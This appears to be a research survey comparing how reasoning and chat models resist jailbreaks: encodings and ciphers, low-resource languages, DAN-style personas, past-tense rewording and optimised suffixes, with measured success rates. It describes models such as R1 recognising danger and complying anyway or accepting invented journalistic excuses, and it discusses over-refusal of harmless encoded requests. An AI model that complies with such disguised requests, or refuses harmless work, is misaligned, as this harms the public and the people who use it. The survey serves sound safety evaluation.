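The highest level took about twice as many attempts to break as the lowest, but the testers still broke it 20 times. The success rates in the second row somewhat exaggerate the benefit of reasoning, because level 1 was tested on prompts that had already beaten the higher levels, while level 5 was tested on prompts that had beaten the lower ones. Even with that exaggeration, the rates showed almost no improvement beyond level 3.

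At all but the lowest setting, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than in typical cases. Zaremba and colleagues suspect that the model got stuck in unproductive loops, although difficult attacks may take longer to reason through. They also found that attackers could attack the model by getting it to reason less, which worked better on o1-mini than on o1-preview. A model that resists most older jailbreaks isn't necessarily robust overall, because attacks designed for reasoning models have succeeded where older ones failed. *Strong but Brittle* (2025) reports success rates above 85% for these newer attacks on OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models at low, medium and high effort.

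According to Zaremba and colleagues, a model can follow safety rules under attack only if the rules exist and the model can separate instructions from other text, knows the rules, and can apply them to unfamiliar cases. They claim to have shown only that reasoning helps a model apply the rules.

### Open models and visible reasoning

Six months later, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, ran similar tests on 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, including smaller models from the R1 series. They set the reasoning length directly, from 100 to 16,000 tokens. If a model reached its limit, they inserted text that ended the reasoning and asked for a final answer. If it stopped early, they added "Wait," to keep it going.

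With more reasoning, Alibaba's QwQ-32B ignored about 75% of instructions planted in a document, up from about 35%. It also protected a secret contained in its instructions in about 80% of tests, up from about 60%. On plain harmful requests, however, extra reasoning made little difference to any model. Qwen3-8B, for example, refused about 70% of them at every reasoning length.

Wu and colleagues suggest that harmful requests are too ambiguous for longer reasoning to resolve. Another difference is that the prompts in the first two tests told the model exactly what to ignore or protect, while for harmful requests it had to rely on rules it had learned in training. This fits Zaremba and colleagues' view that reasoning helps a model apply a rule it already knows.

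The benefit reversed when Wu and colleagues judged the reasoning instead of the answer. R1-Qwen-14B's reasoning stayed free of the planted instruction in about 90% of tests when the limit was 100 tokens, but in less than 20% when it was 16,000. The models' scores on harmful requests fell less over the same range, by 20% to 40%.

They explain the reversal with a simple probability argument. If every token has at least a probability p of being harmful, whatever came before it, then for reasoning of L tokens

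$$\Pr[\text{at least one harmful token}] \ge 1-(1-p)^L$$

If every token has at least a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing something harmful, the chance of harmful output is at least about 1% over 100 tokens and about 80% over 16,000. The weak point of this calculation is its assumption that the risk never disappears. A model that has settled on refusing may write thousands more tokens with almost no chance of producing anything harmful, which could be why harmful requests showed the smallest decline.

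How much the reversal matters depends on the attack. Someone who plants an instruction in a document usually wants to change the final output, so mentioning the instruction in the reasoning does little harm. But someone asking for dangerous instructions can copy them from the reasoning when it is visible, as it is in models like R1. OpenAI hid o1's reasoning, but Wu and colleagues cite a competition in which people extracted hidden reasoning from o1-preview and o1-mini at least ten times each, in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

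*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reason why extra reasoning helps some models more than others. Its Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis (RICH) predicts that extra reasoning helps most when the parts of an attack resemble the model's training data. Reasoning can help a model that is already fairly robust because the model can still follow its safety instructions while under attack. More reasoning doesn't help if the attack has confused the model so thoroughly that it can't use those instructions.

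Researchers tested this on models that read images as well as text. In one experiment, an attacker altered an image to make the model produce an insult, and the researchers added an instruction to ignore any text in the image. They measured the attacker's loss, which is higher when the target output is less likely. After 300 steps, the loss on the most robust of three models was 12.4 without the instruction and 21.1 with it. The instruction made almost no difference on the second model (7.0 and 7.2), and on the least robust model the attack succeeded despite it. In a separate test on a reasoning model, longer reasoning gave little protection until the researchers made the model's image-processing component more robust.

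The hypothesis could explain why reasoning seemed to help o1 more than R1, since OpenAI had trained o1 on written safety rules. But McDonald and colleagues' experiments used altered images, and a jailbreak in ordinary language may not confuse a model the same way.

### Reasoning or safety training?

To find out whether reasoning itself makes a model safer, a tester needs two models, or two settings of one model, that differ in little besides reasoning. R1 and V3 are an imperfect pair because their safety training also differs.

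Tests disagree on whether R1 or V3 is safer. R1 did slightly better than V3 in Krishna and colleagues' garak audit, but far worse in DeepSeek's own jailbreak test, which randomly combined 2,232 jailbreak templates with questions from its safety test set. Without the risk control system, V3 gave unsafe answers 36.4% of the time and R1 85.9%. Most of this gap appeared only with the jailbreaks, since the rates on the same questions without them were 17.6% and 25.2%. *DeepSeek-R1* doesn't specify whether the judge read R1's reasoning or only its answers, which could account for some of the gap.

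The same test shows how easily filters can hide the effect of reasoning. OpenAI's o1 gave unsafe answers to 12.1% of the jailbreaks, but it was tested with OpenAI's external safeguards on. With DeepSeek's filter on, R1's rate dropped to 4.3%.

Turning a chat model into a reasoning model can also damage its safety training. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared chat models with reasoning models made from them. Training the models to imitate a stronger reasoning model reduced their safety score on adversarial prompts from 80% to 20%. This training changed the models' weights, the numerical values that determine their behaviour. The drop therefore measures the effect of the conversion, and the reasoning models might do just as badly if they answered without reasoning first.

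Comparing reasoning models with separately trained chat models can be misleading about the effect of reasoning itself. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) found that reasoning models scored much lower than separately trained chat models on "warm restraint", a trait unrelated to jailbreaks. But when the researchers switched reasoning on and off in 11 models, none became significantly worse with it on, and three improved.

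Claude's extended thinking can also be turned on or off. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* reports that Opus 4.1 responded harmlessly to 98.45% of prohibited requests in standard mode and 99.06% with extended thinking. The margins of error overlap, and these were plain requests rather than jailbreaks, so reasoning had little room to help. In one jailbreak scenario from its 2025 exchange with Anthropic, OpenAI found that the Claude models did better with reasoning off. These comparisons are well matched, but their results so far point in different directions.

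In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) made the same comparison on a larger scale. They gave four open models 2,500 harmful and 2,885 harmless prompts, with thinking on and off, and sampled 32 answers to each prompt in each mode. Between 70% and 97% of prompts got the same majority outcome, refusal or compliance, in both modes. With thinking on, Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning tended to comply more often with both harmful and harmless prompts. GPT-OSS-20B tended to refuse more of both, and no model became better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones.

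One reason may be that the outcome is largely settled before any reasoning appears. Ri and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each model's internal state at the first reasoning token, and it predicted refusals with a balanced accuracy of 76% to 88%. They also cut the reasoning off after its first fifth and sampled several answers from that point, and the answers nearly always agreed. The later reasoning sometimes seemed to change direction, but 71% to 92% of these shifts had no significant effect on the answer.

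The classifier's early predictions were mostly correct, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that these models usually decide whether to refuse by reasoning about it. This doesn't prove that reasoning is useless, since many prompts may have an obvious answer. The classifier was also wrong in a sizeable minority of cases, and the study covered moderately sized models and didn't focus on jailbreaks.

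Extra safety training could change the results much more than switching thinking on. One method reduced Qwen3-8B's compliance with harmful prompts from 86.9% to 30.9%, but raised its refusals of harmless ones from 6.0% to 44.6%. Another raised GPT-OSS-20B's compliance with harmful prompts from 26.5% to 71.7%, possibly because it overwrote some of OpenAI's training. Safety training is therefore a better-supported explanation than reasoning for the large differences between models. Reasoning may still add protection when a developer has trained the model to use it for that purpose, as OpenAI did with o1.

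## Encodings and ciphers

In Base64, the sentence "The cat sat on the mat." becomes `VGhlIGNhdCBzYXQgb24gdGhlIG1hdC4=`. The encoding is public and needs no key. It treats every three characters as 24 binary digits, splits them into four groups of six and writes each group as one of 64 symbols, so "The" becomes "VGhl". Ciphers such as ROT13 replace or rearrange letters. Attackers can also disguise a request by swapping its letters for look-alike symbols or translating it into a language that is rare in the model's training data.

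These disguises depend on the model being able to read the request but not recognising it as one to refuse. Wei and colleagues called this mismatched generalisation.

### Decoding and compliance

For an encoded jailbreak to work, the model has to decode the request and then comply with it. If d is the probability that it decodes the text, and c is the probability that it complies once it has, then

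$$\Pr[\text{success}] = d \times c$$

Better reasoning can move these two factors in opposite directions. A model that works through a cipher letter by letter decodes it more often, which raises d. But it can also check the decoded request against its safety rules, as o1 did in OpenAI's ROT13 example, and that lowers c.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chat model decodes a cipher 30% of the time and complies with 60% of the harmful requests it decodes, so the attack succeeds 18% of the time. Suppose also that a reasoning model decodes the same cipher 90% of the time. If it complies as readily as the chat model, the attack succeeds 54% of the time. If its safety training has cut compliance to 10%, the attack succeeds only 9% of the time. The two models are equally vulnerable when the reasoning model complies with 20% of decoded requests, because it then decodes three times as often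 as the chat model but complies a third as often.

The result also depends on the cipher. A strong chat model may already read Base64 nearly every time, so d has little room to rise, and a reasoning model that refuses more should be safer. With a cipher that chat models can't read, d starts near zero, and better reasoning makes a new attack possible. Wang and colleagues cite these harder ciphers when they suggest that reasoning models may be more vulnerable to jailbreaks. They explain why d should rise, but they don't establish how often a model complies after decoding.

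### How well models decode

*CipherBank* (2025) measured decoding separately from compliance by asking models to decrypt harmless text. R1 scored 25.91 out of 100, against 9.86 for the chat model DeepSeek-V3. If both complied equally often after decoding, jailbreaks using these ciphers would succeed about 2.6 times as often on R1. OpenAI's o1 scored 40.59, but the chat model Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest, at 45.14. An early version of Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B scored only 0.76. Reasoning training therefore doesn't guarantee good decoding, and some models decode fairly well without it.

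R1's score is an average over nine ciphers, with results ranging from 0.38 to 73.28. An audit using only one of the hardest ciphers could make R1 look very safe without testing whether it would refuse anything.

Some open chat models cannot decode the request. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) left ROT13 out of its results because none of its models could decode it, and left Llama-3.1-8B out of the Base64 test for the same reason. Two larger Qwen2.5 models could read Base64, and 18% to 21% of their answers to 150 harmful requests exceeded a modest threshold for harmfulness.

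*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang et al., 2026) found that stronger Claude models decode ciphers that weaker ones can't. However, the paper measured how much ability a jailbroken model keeps, not how often jailbreaks succeed.

### Results on reasoning models

OpenAI's tests of August 2025 give the most direct evidence on o3 and Claude 4. o3 failed mostly on Base64-style prompts, a few translations into low-resource languages (those with little training text) and some combined attacks. Base64, ROT13 and lighter disguises such as leetspeak, which replaces letters with similar-looking digits, occasionally worked on Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. Claude's main weakness in these tests was to requests reworded in the past tense. The chat models GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were susceptible even to light disguises.

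These findings show which attacks accounted for o3's failures, but not how often each attack worked. For example, Base64 prompts could account for eight of ten failures even if o3 had refused hundreds of other Base64 prompts. OpenAI did not publish a success rate for each technique. Each variation of the questions contributed only about 60 prompts per model.

The combined attacks used encoding alongside other techniques. In OpenAI's published example, o3 received a Base64 request for arguments in favour of poaching, along with several rules about the wording and format of its answer. It complied, producing a list of talking points. OpenAI found that reasoning models generally resisted encodings and distracting instructions better than chat models did, but some prompts that used both still worked.

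Protect AI grouped disguised requests into an "evasion" category, where the attack success rate was 42.7 percentage points higher against R1 than against o4-mini. This was the widest gap between the two models in any category, and it means that at least 42.7% of the evasion attacks on R1 succeeded. But the overall gap was about 40 points, so the evasion result doesn't show that encodings were a special weakness of R1.

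*MetaCipher* (Chen, Shao and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 ciphers on 12 models. It found that reasoning models, except DeepSeek's R1, resisted better than chat models, and that trying many ciphers raised the success rate on all of them.

The formula predicts the difference between R1 and OpenAI's models if both can decode the requests but only OpenAI's models have learned to refuse them. An external filter around OpenAI's models would produce the same difference. Krishna and colleagues' comparison of reasoning models with paired chat models could have helped separate these explanations, because all six models have downloadable weights and can be run without an external filter, but none of its seven attack categories covers encoded requests. One category involves unusual character sequences, but it tests whether a model will output control codes that could hijack a user's terminal.

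*SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from May 2026, covers more models, though most of them were old by then. It tests 13 published attacks on ten models, using requests from HarmBench. The attacks include two from 2023: CipherChat, which holds the conversation in a cipher, and Multijail, which translates the request into other languages. The table gives attack success rates for seven of the models.

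| Model | CipherChat | Multijail | Average of 13 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 0.5% | 2% | 16.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 42.5% | 17% | 23.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 50% | 28% | 61.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40% | 21% | 61.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 15.5% | 13% | 23.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 9.5% | 68.5% | 59.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 68% | 48% | 61.9% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo's results fit well with the idea that a model must decode a request before it can comply. It was by far the most vulnerable of the seven models to translated requests, which it could presumably read, but among the least vulnerable to ciphers. In 2023, Wei and colleagues found that it mostly failed to read Base64. Mistral-7B, another weak model, was much more vulnerable to ciphers, which is harder to explain by decoding ability. It may refuse less often in general, since a later version refused only 38% of plain harmful requests in another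 test.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 42.5% is the most surprising figure, because only one of the other 12 attacks worked better on it. This is hard to reconcile with the scattered successes OpenAI reported on Claude 4, but the models, attacks and judges all differed. The benchmark also gives one result for Claude instead of separate results with and without extended thinking, so it can't show whether reasoning helped. It offers no direct evidence about R1, because the DeepSeek model in the table is the chat model V3.

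### Refusing the request or refusing the format

A low jailbreak success rate on encoded requests can mean that a model recognises harm despite the encoding, or that it refuses anything in that format, including harmless text. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) separated these cases by encoding both harmful requests and harmless ones on the same themes. They replaced letters with look-alike characters and tested four open chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using 100 requests in each condition.

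| Share of requests refused | Harmful, plain | Harmless, plain | Harmful, encoded | Harmless, encoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92% | 10% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% | 11% | 91% | 30% |
| Tülu-3-8B | 95% | 16% | 93% | 48% |
| Mistral-7B | 38% | 1% | 91% | 63% |

An ordinary audit would report only the column for harmful encoded requests, where all four models look similarly safe. Zhang and colleagues instead compare them by the harm gap,

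$$\Delta = r_{\text{harmful}} - r_{\text{harmless}}$$

where each r is a refusal rate. With encoded text, the gap is 61 points for Qwen and zero for Llama. Llama refused nearly everything, so its 99% refusal rate says nothing about whether it recognised the harmful requests.

Some refusals were caused by the template around the encoded text. It contains a notice that the text is encoded and instructions to work with it. When Zhang and colleagues put ordinary, readable text in the template, Llama refused 83% of the harmless requests, compared with 10% without the template. Qwen's refusal rate rose only from 11% to 12%, so the look-alike characters caused its extra refusals. The results also varied by encoding. With letters from Unicode's mathematical bold alphabet, Llama refused 59% of harmful requests and 41% of harmless ones.

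Further training can improve a model in ways that the usual measure, its refusal rate on harmful requests, misses. The published versions of Tülu 3 come from successive stages of its training. Between the first and last of these, the refusal rate fell from 79% to 48% on harmless encoded requests and from 99% to 94% on harmful ones. The model had become much better at telling the two apart, but an audit of harmful requests alone would have shown no improvement, or perhaps a slight decline.

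Zhang and colleagues couldn't use Base64 for the comparison because none of the four models could read it. They also found that their automatic judge counted an answer as a refusal when the model had only repeated the encoded text. Both problems make a model look safer than it is.

All four are small, non-reasoning models, so their percentages don't carry over to o1 or R1. But the same ambiguity affects o1-mini's 0.5% on CipherChat.

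### Low-resource languages

Translation works like an encoding that the model learned from ordinary text, and a model that is weak in the language may not understand the request. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 sometimes resisted requests translated into languages such as Guaraní, apparently because they hadn't understood them. If so, a later Claude model with better Guaraní could be easier to jailbreak in that language unless its safety training also improved.

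*Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) reached the same interpretation after translating harmful requests into six languages. Attacks in widely used languages generally succeeded more often than attacks in languages such as Swahili, where the small models couldn't write coherent text.

The effect of language depends on the prompt as well as on the model. Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025), in *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, tested six models in ten languages. The models were safer in high-resource languages when requests were plain, but more vulnerable in those languages when requests included a jailbreak. The formula suggests that weak safety training in a language matters most for plain requests, because a model can understand them even in a language it knows poorly. A jailbreak adds complicated instructions, which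 the model may follow only in a language it knows well.

There is little evidence on how language affects the early reasoning models. Wang and colleagues cite a Spanish safety test in which R1 failed 31.7% of the time and o3-mini 29.5%, a much smaller gap than most English audits found between the two companies' models. But Spanish is a high-resource language, and failure rates in one language can't show that the language caused the failures. Wang and colleagues also cite a test in which attacks on both R1 and V3 succeeded more often in English than in Chinese.

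Developers still consider the problem unsolved. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, warns that safety training can degrade in low-resource languages and in prompts that mix languages. It describes a joint exercise led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, in which government bodies from several countries translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages to test models' safeguards.

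### Which reasoning models remained vulnerable

Of the early reasoning models, R1 has the clearest record of vulnerability to encoding and cipher attacks. Protect AI's audit and the comparison of 21 ciphers both found it weak, though neither shows how often plain Base64 works on it. OpenAI's reasoning models resisted much better, but not completely. Claude 4 was only occasionally vulnerable in OpenAI's test, while the 42.5% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet suggests that the earlier model was more vulnerable to at least one cipher attack.

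OpenAI listed Base64-style prompts separately from combined attacks among o3's failures, so encoding alone probably worked in at least some cases. There is less evidence about encoding alone for the other models, because cipher attacks usually include instructions that can themselves affect the answer, as the template did with Llama. Combining techniques seems to help the attacker, as it did with the chat models of 2023.

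These tests don't give a success rate for encodings on the leading models of late 2026. Those models can probably read most of the ciphers that earlier models couldn't, so failing to understand a harmful request no longer protects them. Either the model must refuse the request after decoding it, or an external filter must be able to decode it and block it.

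## Role-play templates and reworded requests

Role-play and rewording leave the harmful request in plain language, so nearly any model can understand it, and the attack's success depends on whether the model complies. A role-play prompt frames the request using a story, a character or a special mode with its own rules. Rewording asks for much the same thing without this framing, in a form the model has seldom learned to refuse, such as a question about what people did in the past.

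### Why a persona can override a refusal

Wei and colleagues counted DAN as a case of competing objectives because its detailed instructions for playing a character conflict with the model's safety training. The prompt also tells the model to begin its answer with the character's name, which makes a refusal a less natural continuation. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* puts claims that a request is for education or research in the same category because they also appeal to the model's training to be helpful.

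Wei and colleagues took popular persona prompts from a jailbreak-sharing website in April 2023 and tried them on three chat models. The table gives the share of 32 harmful requests on which each of three prompts succeeded.

| Persona prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | 97% | 75% | 0% |
| Developer mode with a rant | 97% | 50% | 9% |
| Developer mode v2 | 78% | 53% | 0% |

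The paper's text reports a 0% success rate for every role-play attack on Claude, but its table includes the 9%, or three requests. Even so, the gap between developers was already very wide before reasoning models existed.

A fourth persona never worked on GPT-4 as a user message. It succeeded on 53% of the requests when the researchers moved it to the system prompt, which normally holds a developer's standing instructions.

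### DAN on reasoning models

In the garak audit by Krishna and colleagues, DAN prompts had these attack success rates by attempt:

| Chat model and reasoning model | Chat | Reasoning | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 26.0% | 26.2% | +0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder and QwQ-32B | 26.1% | 31.3% | +5.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B and Nemotron | 59.6% | 65.9% | +6.3 |

Krishna and colleagues suggest that reasoning models' own reasoning sometimes leads them to follow the DAN instructions, but they didn't test this explanation, and R1 shows no sign of the effect. The differences in the other two pairs are small enough that the mismatches within those pairs could explain them. The model's developer mattered far more than whether the model reasoned, since DAN prompts worked more than twice as often on the Llama pair as on R1 and V3.

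Two months later, OpenAI got a different result on Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, finding DAN and developer-mode prompts "largely neutralized". It had occasional success with "evil-system" overrides, apparently the kind of system-prompt persona that had worked on GPT-4 in 2023.

Both findings can be true because they concern different models. Krishna and colleagues tested six open models and no Claude model, and OpenAI tested none of those six. OpenAI also based its finding on reading the failures and gave no success rate for it, so a few attempts may have succeeded. The finding is weak evidence that reasoning defeats DAN, because Claude v1.3, which had no extended thinking, already resisted nearly all the persona prompts in 2023.

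R1 did much worse in DeepSeek's own test with jailbreak templates than it did in garak. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1 gave unsafe answers 85.9% of the time with the templates, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 26.2% of the time, up from 10.7% without them. DeepSeek doesn't state how many of the templates were role-plays, so these figures can't replace the garak results for DAN.

### Fictional and journalistic framings

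An attacker can also invent a reason for asking instead of giving the model a persona. In *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) sent five models 810 adversarial prompts from the public WildGuard test set. Their examples include requests from a supposed novelist and journalist. GPT-4o judged the answers.

| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 92.08% |
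| R1-70B (Llama 3.3 retrained on R1's outputs) | 89.25% |
| Llama 3.3 | 87.39% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.18% |
| o3-mini | 77.10% |

With 810 prompts, the seven-point gap between R1 and o3-mini is unlikely to be due to chance. But the gap is much smaller than in most audits that compared R1 with OpenAI's reasoning models, and o3-mini still failed on more than three-quarters of the prompts.

R1's rate is close to the 85.9% in DeepSeek's test. The two tests differ more on V3, which gave unsafe answers to only 36.4% of DeepSeek's jailbreaks. DeepSeek's judge had a separate category for relevant answers that warned about the risks, and it put more than half of V3's answers there. A judge with different criteria might have counted some of those as unsafe.

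R1 shows its reasoning, so Zhou and colleagues could see where it went wrong. They found three patterns:

- R1 noticed the danger and carried on with the user's instructions. Asked for a website for a fake charity run by an "evil" chatbot, it observed that the chatbot was trying to get around safety measures, then turned to meeting the user's detailed requirements.
- R1 noticed the danger and accepted the excuse. It reasoned that explaining how to forge medical documents could enable misuse, but that the user had a journalistic purpose.
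- R1 never considered safety. It treated a novelist's question about secretly monitoring someone's computer as a problem of plot and realism.

More reasoning would probably help least with the third pattern, because the model isn't checking a rule. The second is harder to fix, since novelists and journalists ask such questions and a model that refused every such question would be less useful. These patterns come from selected examples, and Zhou and colleagues don't report how often each occurred.

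### Blocking a text or blocking a technique

When a model refuses DAN, its developer may have made it resistant to role-play in general, or may only have taught it to recognise a famous prompt. A tester can separate these cases with three prompts: the famous text with a harmful request, a newly written persona with the same request, and the famous text with a harmless request. The expected results are:

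| What the developer has done | Famous text, harmful request | New persona, harmful request | Famous text, harmless request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked the text | Refuses | Complies | Refuses |
| Blocked this kind of role-play altogether | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Taught the model to judge the request inside the role-play | Refuses | Refuses | Answers |

Claude v1.3 refused in both the first and third columns, which rules out the last row. Wei and colleagues used only well-known personas, so their results don't show which of the other two rows applies.

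Adversa AI avoided DAN as its role-play prompt because developers might have added it to their training data, or set a filter to recognise it as a "signature", without fixing the underlying weakness. It used a less popular variant of DAN instead, which worked on four of the seven models, including R1, and failed on o1, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The three failures suggest that OpenAI and Anthropic had blocked more than the exact DAN text. The evidence is only one prompt and one question, though, and the variant was public, so the two companies could have trained on it too. Adversa AI didn't try DAN for comparison, so its test can't show whether the other four developers had blocked the famous version. But in the garak results for R1, DAN prompts still worked on about a quarter of attempts, so DeepSeek hadn't fully blocked even the well-known texts.

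Adversa AI also tried a template it had published nearly two years earlier, which combined several approaches. The template worked on the same four models, which surprised the company. This was close to a pure replay of the old attack with a new question, so the attacker needed no new ideas.

Old persona texts continued to work on some much newer models. Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, tested 32 open models at Huawei and compared 56 ready-made jailbreak techniques on eight of them. Role-play was among the three most effective groups, along with optimised suffixes and prompts that suppress refusals or dictate how the answer begins. AIM, one of the prompts from the 2023 test, succeeded every time on four of the eight:

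- Google's Gemma-3-27B
- Mistral's Ministral-3-14B-Instruct
- Huawei's openPangu-Embedded-7B
- ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B

All four models came out in 2025, more than two years after ChatGPT users started sharing such prompts. Gemma-3-27B is the most striking case, because it failed completely on a single public prompt even though its overall attack success rate was among the five lowest of the 32 models.

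Li and colleagues counted a response as unsafe if either the reasoning or the answer contained harmful material, which can make reasoning models look worse. On one benchmark, four models whose reasoning can be switched on or off failed an average of 16.3% of the time with it on and 9.3% with it off. The rate with reasoning on was 10.8% when only the answers were counted. This rule doesn't explain AIM's success on Gemma or Ministral-3-14B-Instruct, which answer without a separate reasoning stage. The study tested its commercial models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, only with a different attack, so it has no role-play results for them.

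More recently, FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro in May 2026 and found that a fake developer test mode prompt written for the previous model still worked on it unchanged.

### A harmless test with a maths tutor

OpenAI's exchange with Anthropic also tested role changes that don't resemble DAN. The system message told each model to act as a maths tutor who guides students without giving away the answer, and the user then offered various reasons to reveal it. The answers were harmless, so the test shows how role-play works without anyone having to judge whether an answer is dangerous.

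Seven of the prompts failed against every model, including ones that told the tutor it was now a superhero, was on a game show, or had won an award and could break the rules for a day. OpenAI considered these role changes far-fetched. The prompts that worked on most of the models changed the role in more believable ways, often with a hint of authority or urgency. In the most successful one, which worked on all but one of the models, the user calmly claimed to be a fellow tutor who was evaluating the model's teaching and needed to see a full solution.

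Believability doesn't explain every result. One successful prompt congratulated the tutor and offered a reward, much like the award prompt that failed. The clearest difference is that the failed prompt openly invited the tutor to break the rules, while the successful one presented a full solution as a chance to show its skills. DAN prompts also openly describe a character that ignores the rules, which may make them easier to recognise than a role where giving the answer seems normal.

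OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini did very well. So did Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking off, which beat Opus 4 with thinking on by a wide margin. These are two different models, so their scores alone don't isolate the effect of reasoning. But OpenAI found that the Claude models did better without reasoning in one jailbreak scenario, presumably this one. This may be because reasoning gives a model more opportunity to accept a plausible excuse, as R1 did with the journalist.

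The two best performers, o3 and Sonnet 4, failed on different prompts:

| | More likely to resist | More likely to accept |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | Claims that the tutoring rules had changed, or that the user was a colleague | Appeals to outside authority or to a student's needs |
| Sonnet 4 | Appeals to outside authority or to a student's needs | Claims that the tutoring rules had changed, or that the user was a colleague |

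An attacker who knew these patterns could choose the right excuse for each model, which an average score doesn't reflect. But the tutors were protecting only one instruction, about homework. A model that gives a maths answer to someone who claims to be a colleague may still refuse to help the same person with a weapon, because its safety training covers weapons.

### Asking about the past

Rewording can succeed without a persona or an excuse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, had GPT-3.5 Turbo turn 100 harmful requests into questions about the past. They allowed up to 20 attempts per request and counted a request as broken if any attempt worked. They then repeated the test with questions about the future. These are the success rates by request, with GPT-4 as the judge except in the last column:

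| Model | Direct request | Future tense | Past tense | Past tense, Llama-3 70B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 61% | 88% | 65% |
| o1-mini | 3% | 45% | 84% | 50% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 56% | 78% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 5% | 53% | 25% |

The large budget isn't the only reason for the high rates. On GPT-4o, a single past-tense attempt already worked on 57% of the requests.

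The first reasoning models did only slightly better than GPT-4o against requests reworded into the past tense, and an external filter may explain the improvement. OpenAI's input filter for the o1 models blocked 78% of direct requests but 27% of past-tense ones. The rewording therefore got past both the filter and the models' own training.

One explanation is that models learn to associate refusal with cues that a historical question lacks, such as a command to produce something harmful. The results by topic fit this idea. The technique worked on nearly all requests about hacking and fraud for most models, but less often on requests about harassment, disinformation and sexual content. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that requests on these last three topics contain more obvious warning words, which remain when the tense changes.

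The future tense worked less well, which suggests that the past tense does more than change the grammar. The researchers think safety training may include more harmful requests about future or hypothetical events, or models may treat historical questions as more innocent. When jailbreaks succeeded against o1, it typically acknowledged in its reasoning summary that the request might be harmful, but often answered anyway because the question was about history. R1 responded to the journalist in a similar way.

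Rewording a request as a question about the past can also make it a different, less dangerous request. The o1 models often gave general information where the original request had asked for a finished article or a detailed recipe. In OpenAI's tests of August 2025, Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 answered a question about past methods of promoting racism by listing segregation laws, propaganda and similar history, with a note on its educational value. In the same tests, o4-mini answered a question about how restaurant owners had fooled health inspectors in enough detail to help someone planning to do the same. OpenAI treated both kinds of answer as failures, but only o4-mini's gives clear practical help.

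In those tests, the past tense was the most effective variation against Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. It worked less well on o3, and much more consistently on the chat models GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The results don't include a success rate, so they can't be used to measure how much o3 had improved on o1-preview's 78%.

A developer can quite easily train a model to resist this particular rewording. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse past-tense versions of 50 requests, mixed with ordinary conversations, and tested it on 50 others. When refusals made up 2% of the training examples, the attack's success rate fell from 74% to 24%. At 5% it fell to zero, but the model then refused 22% of harmless requests on similar topics, up from 3%.

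The training worked on requests that the model hadn't seen, so it did more than block particular texts. But the researchers didn't test the retrained model on the future tense or other rewordings, so the model may have learned only to refuse harmful questions about the past. The same may be true of o3. Their paper had been public for nine months when o3 came out, so OpenAI had time to train against the past tense specifically, and its published results don't show whether o3 resists rewordings that nobody has publicised.

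## Adversarial suffixes and automated prompt search

The optimised suffixes of 2023 came from a search method called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), from the same year, uses one language model to write readable prompts that jailbreak another.

### How the searches work

GCG doesn't search for a harmful answer directly. It searches for a suffix that makes the model likely to begin with an agreeing phrase, such as "Sure, here is". This exploits the same weakness as the attack in which Wei and colleagues dictated how the answer should open. If x is the request, s the suffix and y₁ to yₘ the tokens of the agreeing phrase, GCG tries to minimise the loss

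$$\mathcal{L}(s) = -\sum_{j=1}^{m} \log p(y_j \mid x, s, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1})$$

The loss falls as the phrase becomes more probable. GCG selects which tokens to change using gradients, which estimate how each change would affect the loss. Calculating gradients requires the model's weights, so outsiders can run GCG on R1 but not on o1.

Some suffixes work on models other than those used to find them. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how suffixes optimised on several open models at once also worked on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

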